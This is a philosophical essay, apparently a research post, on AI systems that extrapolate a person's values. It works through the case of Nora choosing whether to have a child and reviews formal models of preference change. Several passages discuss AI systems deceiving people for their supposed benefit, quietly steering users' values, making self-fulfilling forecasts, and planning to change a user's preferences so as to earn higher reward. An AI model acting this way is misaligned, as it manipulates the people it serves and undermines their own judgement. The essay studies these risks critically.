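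Another reply is that the idea of full reflection can be vague and still be useful. Nobody knows exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but some men are plainly bald. In the same way, many procedures plainly count as reflection and many plainly don't. Nora might still want to keep her promises and stay in touch with her sister under any reasonable procedure. Carlsmith adds that even if her possible selves disagreed, she might do well to defer to any of them, because each would know much more than she does now. This reply is strong and may cover most of what a system does for Nora from day to day, but it doesn't help with decisions that fall in the vague area. If reasonable procedures give different answers about whether she should have a child, a designer who picks one of those answers is making a choice.

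Possible selves may also agree about what to avoid. Few of anyone's idealized selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so a system can rule these things out without settling what else the person would value. *Position* (2026), a paper on choosing goals for AI, looks for similar agreement about means. Accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help with almost any set of goals. CEV already relies on accuracy and competence, because it is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and people can check for both today. An AI following CEV might deceive people if it concluded that their idealized selves would approve of a well-meant deception. Under the proposal in *Position*, it would have to stay honest whatever the extrapolation showed.

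This would be valuable because it would stop a system from lying to Nora about either life, but an honest system could still recommend either one. Forethought also warns that agreement about useful things can break down as technology improves. Today, people who care about pleasure and people who care about satisfying preferences both want good health. If each group could design lives around its own goal, those lives might have little in common.

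### If there is a truth about value

A moral realist believes that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, reflection is more like measurement, and designers choose best when the experiences, their order and the stopping point lead a person to accurate conclusions about what is valuable. If Nora should put family first, the 15 orders that end in X lead her astray, and the fact that they are the majority doesn't make X right. The egoist novel offers insight if egoism is true and distorts people's judgement if it isn't. Realism also accounts for the common belief that people who came to reject slavery had learned something.

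If realism is correct, choosing a procedure need not mean choosing Nora's values. *The Specification Trap* accepts that aligning an AI would then mean estimating the true values, but points out that realism provides no method for inferring them from data about behaviour. There is no agreed list of moral truths to check a procedure against, so designers who disagreed about Nora could each believe that their own procedure was the accurate one.

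Realism also changes the system's target from what Nora would think after reflection to what is valuable. Her views after reflection would be only evidence about that. Forethought argues that if there is a correct moral view, it would probably strike most people as very strange. They might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because they didn't want it to change them. Even a perfect forecast of Nora's reflection could then be a poor guide to what is valuable.

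A realist can also accept that neither of Nora's lives is better overall, though each might be better in some ways.

### Changes that happen and commitments that make reasons

Chang has developed an account of choices like this. Suppose that Nora is considering only how well her life would go, and that neither life seems better overall. To test whether the two lives are exactly equal in value, imagine adding a part-time nanny to the life with a child. If they were equal, this small improvement would make parenthood the better choice. If it doesn't, the lives are what Chang calls on a par, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. This fits the common feeling that it would be odd to decide whether to have children by tossing a coin.

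Chang distinguishes reasons that the world gives a person from reasons that she creates by committing herself. When the given reasons leave two lives on a par, Nora can commit herself to some feature of one of them, such as the bond between parent and child. In Chang's view, this commitment gives her a new reason to have a child, and may make having one the choice she has most reason to make. She has changed who she is before any child is born. But people can't create whatever reasons they like, because the given reasons come first. If having a child would make Nora suicidal, no commitment could make it the right choice.

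She could also have a child without committing to it, either by drifting into it because all her friends are having children or by picking it arbitrarily, which Chang calls plumping. Becoming a mother could still transform her, but the change would be something that happened to her. In her 2017 paper *Hard Choices*, quoted in Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions*, Chang concludes that in such choices "we make ourselves who we are".

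A system might still be able to predict which life Nora would commit to. But if Chang is right, the prediction would not give her the reason that committing would. Until she commits, the two lives are on a par for her. If the system arranged one of them because it foresaw her commitment, she would be drifting into that life.

Someone could reply that commitments only reveal preferences that people already have. Repeated simulations might provide some evidence. Suppose the system simulated Nora's decision a hundred times, changing only trivial details such as the weather. If she committed to having a child in 98 of them, this would suggest that something about her already favoured it, and that the system had found it. If she did so in 51, probably nothing about her already favoured either choice, and her commitment would be settling an open question. The system would also have to establish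 that her lives really were on a par, since one might be slightly better in a way that it had failed to detect.

### Hypothetical selves as advisors

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by asking which hypothetical versions of himself he trusts. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version that can travel anywhere in space and time, watch how alternative histories turn out, and take as long as it likes. The ghost is no cleverer than he is, which makes him trust it more. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, redesign its mind and found a civilization. As the ghosts become stranger, he becomes less sure that he should share their values, and learning more about them seems unlikely to settle whether he should.

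Carlsmith concludes that he can consult many ghosts and decide how far to defer to each, without having to find the one whose values are authoritative. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self even if every idealization procedure led to it.

This seems right about what a forecast can do on its own. The altruist who learns that a novel would make him an egoist has learned something about himself, but that doesn't oblige him to start behaving like one. He also has more to lose by deferring than Nora does, because he has firm convictions to give up, while she feels no strong pull either way.

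It is harder to say what would make rejecting an advisor a mistake. Carlsmith can still count ordinary errors about means, such as Fred's belief about the boxes. But he admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice could avoid being arbitrary when no further standard determines whether it is right. Nora's choice of advisors also depends on what she has experienced so far. If she had nursed her father last year, she might listen to different ones. But she has actually lived through the experiences that shaped her choice, which gives her a claim to decide that the designers lack when they choose the order of her simulated experiences.

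### When "prediction" is the right word

An extrapolation is clearly a prediction when it specifies the whole process the person would go through. For example, a system might predict that if Nora worked abroad, nursed her father, looked after the baby and read philosophy, in that order, she would judge a year later that her independence mattered most. This prediction doesn't settle whether she ought to share that judgement now.

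The system can leave part of the process unspecified if the answer doesn't depend on it. If all 24 orders lead to X, it doesn't need to mention the order. The claim becomes stronger as it covers more of the procedures that Nora would recognise as reflection, including those with different experiences and stopping points. If the answers differ, the system can still make a prediction by reporting their distribution and explaining how it weighted them.

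Nora can also settle the open points herself. If she decides, before seeing any results, that she wants to know how she would probably turn out without intervention, the 70 per cent figure for Y is a prediction that answers her question. She chose the procedure, and the system only worked out the result. If she is undecided about the procedure, the system can't get the same authority by guessing what she would choose after more reflection, because it would have to decide what kind of reflection to imagine.

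"Prediction" is the wrong word when a system gives a single answer that depends on a decision its designers made for Nora. If they weight the orders equally and the system's answer is that her reflective self puts independence first, that weighting is part of the answer, however accurate the 24 forecasts behind it are. Suppose the system then acts on the answer and finds her a job abroad before her father needs nursing. Every order in which she goes abroad first ends in X, so Nora will come to put her independence first, and the system will appear to have predicted her values correctly.

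## What can an extrapolating system do when a change of values lies on the path?

The system made its own forecast come true in the case of Nora's job abroad. Designers could try to prevent this by limiting how a system uses predictions about a person's possible future selves. Yudkowsky proposed some such limits in 2004, along with three rough measures for deciding when to apply them.

### Distance, spread and muddle

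Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. At a medium distance, a person would need a long education and a lot of argument before the wish became obvious to her. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. The distance is short if Betty would admit this when someone pointed it out, and medium if she would take years to accept it.

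Nora's possible love for a child is harder to place on Yudkowsky's scale, which measures how much explaining a wish needs. She can easily understand the claim that she would love her child, so the distance looks short. But if Paul is right, no argument would let her appreciate why that love should outweigh her independence, and she may need experience instead.

Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is. Someone may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because the wish depends on random events, on facts nobody knows or on calculations that would take too long. In the model with 24 orders of experience, there is spread in Nora's values, since without intervention she has a 70 per cent chance of putting family first. A system can remove that spread by fixing one order in advance, which makes its output more definite but adds no information about her.

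Muddle is self-contradiction. A muddled person would not want a banana if she got one, but would complain if she didn't. The person in Bykvist's marriage example is muddled in the same way. Nora is the opposite, because she would come to favour whichever life she had. A system that checked her for muddle would find none, even though by choosing a life for her it would also give her the values that approve of that life.

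### Warnings and recommendations

Yudkowsky suggests that distance, spread and muddle should weaken a future self's recommendations much faster than its warnings. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's very distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but he doesn't think it is a good reason to fill their lives with cheesecake now.

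He gives no formula, but invented numbers can show how such a rule could work. Suppose each unit of distance halves the weight of a recommendation but reduces the weight of a warning by only a tenth. At a distance of five units, a recommendation keeps about 3 per cent of its weight and a warning about 59 per cent. If the distant selves would value cheesecake at 100 and have an 80 per cent chance of existing, their recommendation counts for 2.5 and their warning for about 47. The rule would reject a recommendation to eat cheesecake at every meal, because the harm to people would be far greater than 2.5. It would heed a warning to leave the existing cheesecakes alone, because the inconvenience would be much less than 47.

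The asymmetry makes sense because preventing one outcome leaves nearly all the others available, while bringing one about rules out nearly all the others. Following a mistaken warning therefore usually does little harm.

This works well when Nora's possible selves ask for something small. If the mother she might become would hate to have missed the chance of a child, the system could remind Nora to find out how long she is likely to stay fertile. It works badly for the main decision, whether to have a child, because one self can warn her against having one, the other can warn her against missing the chance, and neither warning is narrower than the other.

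Within two days of writing these rules, Yudkowsky made them optional. He worried that requiring very wide agreement before any bold step would make it too hard for a system to correct its programmers' first design. A similar worry applies to a single person, because a rule that discounts every distant recommendation also discounts advice from a self who has learned something important.

### Leaving options open

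Under CEV, the system should also leave people's options open and wait when the future depends on decisions they have not made yet. If spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to set the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely, rather than guess.

The programmers might then try a different definition of what people want. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since log₂ 3 is about 1.6. That is very little for humanity's whole future, but one bit is enough to settle whether Nora has a child. If one reasonable procedure favoured her having a child and another favoured her not having one, the programmers could decide the matter for her by choosing between them.

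A system that waited could still do a lot for Nora, such as helping her save money and look after her health. More generally, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour actions that preserve or expand their ability to shape their own future, including their ability to change their mind.

Researchers often measure this ability by how much a person's choice of action determines what happens next. If Nora has four options that reliably lead to four different lives, her choice carries up to 2 bits of information about her future. If the four options lead to only two different lives, her choice carries at most 1 bit.

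A rule like this tends to recommend delay when applied to parenthood. At thirty-two, Nora can have a child now, later or never. Waiting a year keeps nearly all of these possibilities open, while having a child permanently removes the possibility of remaining childless. The same reasoning applies at thirty-three and thirty-four. If the system advised her each year to wait, she could end up childless without ever having decided to be. Its designers could add a deadline, but they would have to choose the date. They would also have to decide how to count the possibilities that only parents have, such as a second child or grandchildren.

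### Small steps that each version approves

One reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed a version of the step-by-step approval described earlier. The reader thought it would work best at the beginning, when the improvements are obvious and urgent, and would leave the hard questions about idealization for later. But even the easy steps involve value judgements, because people have conflicting desires and an early step can strengthen some of them over others.

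Yudkowsky describes a similar process for defining wisdom. A system can predict what Nora would mean by wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then predict what that slightly wiser Nora would mean by it, and continue until the answers stabilize. It can't start from the definition a wise Nora would choose, because it would already need to know which Nora was wise. He adds that the system should keep track of the growing distance from the present Nora.

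An extrapolating system needs to check each later version of a person against the original person's values, because small changes can add up even if each version approves of the next. Suppose Nora likes to spend ten hours a week with her friends, and thinks that any version of her who wanted fewer than six would have lost something important. Each version is content for the next to want one hour less. The second Nora then wants nine hours, and the sixth wants five, which the first Nora would reject.

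The designers could require the first Nora to approve every version, which would stop the chain at six hours. But she could then use her present values to reject anything she might learn. Yudkowsky raises this problem by imagining Americans in 1800 who can see the year 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this.

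He considers giving the final check to someone else, a "Last Judge" whom the programmers would choose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Nora might give this job to her sister, who could notice that the sixth Nora had drifted. But her sister would judge by her own idea of a good life, and might be too pleased at the prospect of a niece to be neutral.

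Small steps also suit some changes better than others. Nora can give up her evenings with friends an hour at a time, but having a child can't be broken into small steps.

### Letting the person live through the change

Yudkowsky's list of ways to help Fred includes letting him open the wrong box, so that he learns to choose more carefully. Similarly, instead of simulating Nora's year abroad and acting on the result, a system could help her spend the year there and make the decision easier to reverse. It could negotiate the right to return to her old job, find a tenant for her flat so that she doesn't sell it, and agree a date with her for reviewing the move. It could also keep a letter she writes before leaving about what she hopes not to lose.

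This avoids deciding which simulated Nora to consult, since only one Nora will have had the experience. Her new values would also be ones she really holds, which on Briggs's view gives them an authority that a simulation's values lack. But it would take a year of her life, and she might spend that year away from her father when he is ill.

Being able to come home protects Nora if she dislikes living abroad. But, as with Ullmann-Margalit's trial periods, the year may change the values she judges it by, and then she may not want to come home. The letter could remind her that she once cared about other things, but she might see it as written by someone who had never lived anywhere else.

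Nora can't undo becoming a parent. Looking after her sister's baby for a month is reversible, but it leaves out much of what makes having a child transformative. The system's choice of trials could also influence her. If it arranged a year abroad and never mentioned the baby, Nora would choose freely at every point and would still be more likely to end up putting her independence first.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

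A system can change Nora's values just by telling her what it expects them to be. Suppose she would have a 70 per cent chance of putting family first if the system said nothing, but hearing a forecast changes her chance to 40 per cent plus half the forecast figure. Announcing 70 per cent would raise her chance to 75, and announcing 75 would raise it to 77.5, so both forecasts would be wrong. Only a forecast of 80 per cent would be accurate, because 40 plus half of 80 is 80.

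If the forecast has a stronger effect, more than one announcement can be accurate. Suppose Nora is so undecided that she tends to go along with whatever she hears. Hearing a figure above 50 per cent gives her a 90 per cent chance of putting family first, and hearing a lower figure gives her a 20 per cent chance. The system can then announce either 90 per cent or 20 per cent and be exactly right. Accuracy is no reason to prefer one to the other, but the system's choice will probably determine what she comes to value.

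People like Nora may be especially easy to influence in this way. In the research on choice that Kanwal and Tran review, people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Telling Nora she has a 70 per cent chance of being glad may affect her differently from telling her she has a 30 per cent chance of not being glad.

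AI systems can also be persuasive when persuasion is their task. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information about the people it addressed, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. In another experiment, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current systems may well have a larger effect.

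Yudkowsky noticed a version of the problem in CEV. The system would look ahead to learn what people will come to value, but its own output would be one of the main influences on that future. He was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite regress. He also guessed that a CEV should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophies. If everyone consulted their extrapolated selves, those selves might only know how to answer a question by consulting an extrapolated self.

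Staying silent would keep the system from influencing Nora with an announcement, but it could still influence her through its actions. If it quietly arranged the job abroad, she would not know there was a forecast to question. A sealed forecast, which the system neither reveals nor acts on, avoids both problems, but it would not help Nora decide.

### What to maximize when preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the standard model of an AI that learns from rewards, a fixed function scores the results of the AI's actions. In their model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, written θ, which the AI's actions can change. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach.

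Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, influencing him becomes worthwhile from the third step, when the total reaches −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person can change irreversibly from one state of mind to another. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

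It seems obvious that the AI should leave Bob alone, partly because the example is about conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If the AI were encouraging a shy man to join a choir, we might be glad that it had ignored his first reaction. So whether the AI should influence someone may depend on something that isn't in the numbers.

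One paper compares eight objectives that an AI could have and finds that each one either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Permits any influence she ends up approving |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in her starting values |
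| Natural shifts | The person's as she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her develop further |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence on how her values develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at the next step | Can still influence her, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | That of one state of mind which someone has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
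| Unambiguous improvement | That of every state of mind she could reach, all of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues place CEV in the privileged row. Picking the right θ doesn't guarantee the person will end up with it. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that served his ambition would encourage him to write, and would keep doing so after he had become miserable and changed his mind.

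The last row, the team's own proposal, shows that all of Nora's possible selves might agree on little. The self who prizes her independence would consider helping her to have a child worse than doing nothing, and the mother would think the same of helping her to avoid having one. A system with this objective could still help with things they all want, such as finding a good dentist. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the AI knew every state of mind a person could reach and how its actions would affect them, so better forecasts would not remove the difficulty.

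### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran build on this model but don't think a system can avoid influencing people, or that it should always try to. They propose that it should try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints. It should keep her options open when it is unsure, avoid creating too much conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values, and not make her factual beliefs less accurate. It should also limit how much it changes her values, and she should not reject the course of events when she looks back on it at the end. The paper contains no experiments.

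The constraint on looking back doesn't help Nora choose, since she would endorse either life. The limit on influence is more promising. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected values under the system's behaviour with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They cap both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time.

Suppose a score from 0 to 100 represents how much priority Nora gives to family, and the baseline stays at 40. The system raises her score by one point a month, so the gap from the baseline is 1 in the first month, 2 in the second and so on. If the cap on the gap is 5, the system exceeds it in the sixth month. If the cap on the sum of the gaps is 30, the system exceeds it in the eighth month, when the sum reaches 36. Because each gap is measured from the baseline and not from the month before, slow drift that step-by-step approval allows will still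 exceed the limit.

However, the formula compares averages, which can hide large changes. Suppose the system pushes Nora into a crisis that is equally likely to leave her at 10 or at 70. Her expected score is still 40, so the measured influence is zero.

The baseline matters too. Suppose Nora decides to have a child, asks the system to help her find fertility treatment, and would have stayed childless without that help. If the baseline is minimal intervention, the system counts as having caused all the changes that motherhood brings, and the limit might prevent it from helping. If the baseline is a conscientious doctor, who would have found her the same treatment, the system has hardly influenced her. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing the baseline and the caps involves value judgements. They note that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, who may need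 help to change direction.

### Holding someone to her present values

A system that avoids changing people can also keep them from changing. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study this with a mathematical model in which each person has a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a record of its user's values and updates it as they change. The user's values gradually adapt to her changing circumstances, but because she relies on the assistant, they are also pulled towards the record, which is always slightly out of date.

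If circumstances change at a steady rate, the user's values trail behind them by a fixed number of steps:

lag = (1 + *α*/*λ*) / *w*

Here *w* is how quickly she adapts by herself, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record, and *λ* is how quickly it updates the record. With *w* at the paper's default of 0.05, she is 20 steps behind if the assistant doesn't pull her at all, and 40 steps behind if *α* and *λ* are both at their default of 0.1. If the assistant then updates its record a tenth as fast, she is 220 steps behind.

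She may not notice, because the record trails her values by only 1/*λ* steps (10 with the default settings), however strong the pull is. The assistant seems to know her well, so she keeps using it while both of them fall further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their simulation of 1,000 users whose circumstances changed suddenly, those with a stronger pull from their assistants took longer to recover.

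After Nora had a child, an assistant like this might keep booking the late dinners and work trips she used to enjoy. She would accept some of them out of habit, and might adapt to her new life more slowly than she would have without it. Before the birth, it might never have suggested spending a month with her sister's baby, because nothing in her record showed an interest in babies. The record would then look accurate partly because the assistant had kept her from experiences that might have changed it.

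But the model assumes that adapting is good. It measures how well users do by how closely their values fit their circumstances, so anything that slows their adaptation is harmful almost by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some social changes are for the worse, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a strong pull towards older values could then protect people. Parfit's young Russian would have been grateful for an assistant that held him to his socialism. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which Alice asks her AI to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some.

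Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant should weaken its pull when the user's values are far from what her circumstances call for, and restore it once her values have caught up. In their simulations, this freed users whom a constant pull had trapped, but only if the assistant also updated its record of their values faster. Otherwise the record stayed at the old values, and the pull dragged users back to them when it returned.

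To do this, an assistant would need to be able to tell what Nora's circumstances call for. A new baby plainly calls for fewer late dinners. Whether it calls for her to care less about her career is much less clear, and an assistant that assumed so would be pushing her towards one idea of motherhood. Updating the record quickly is also risky. If Nora became depressed after the birth, an assistant that learned her new values within a few weeks might conclude that she no longer cared about her friends, and stop suggesting that she see them. It could keep both the old and new records until she recovered and then ask her again, but someone would have to judge when she had recovered.
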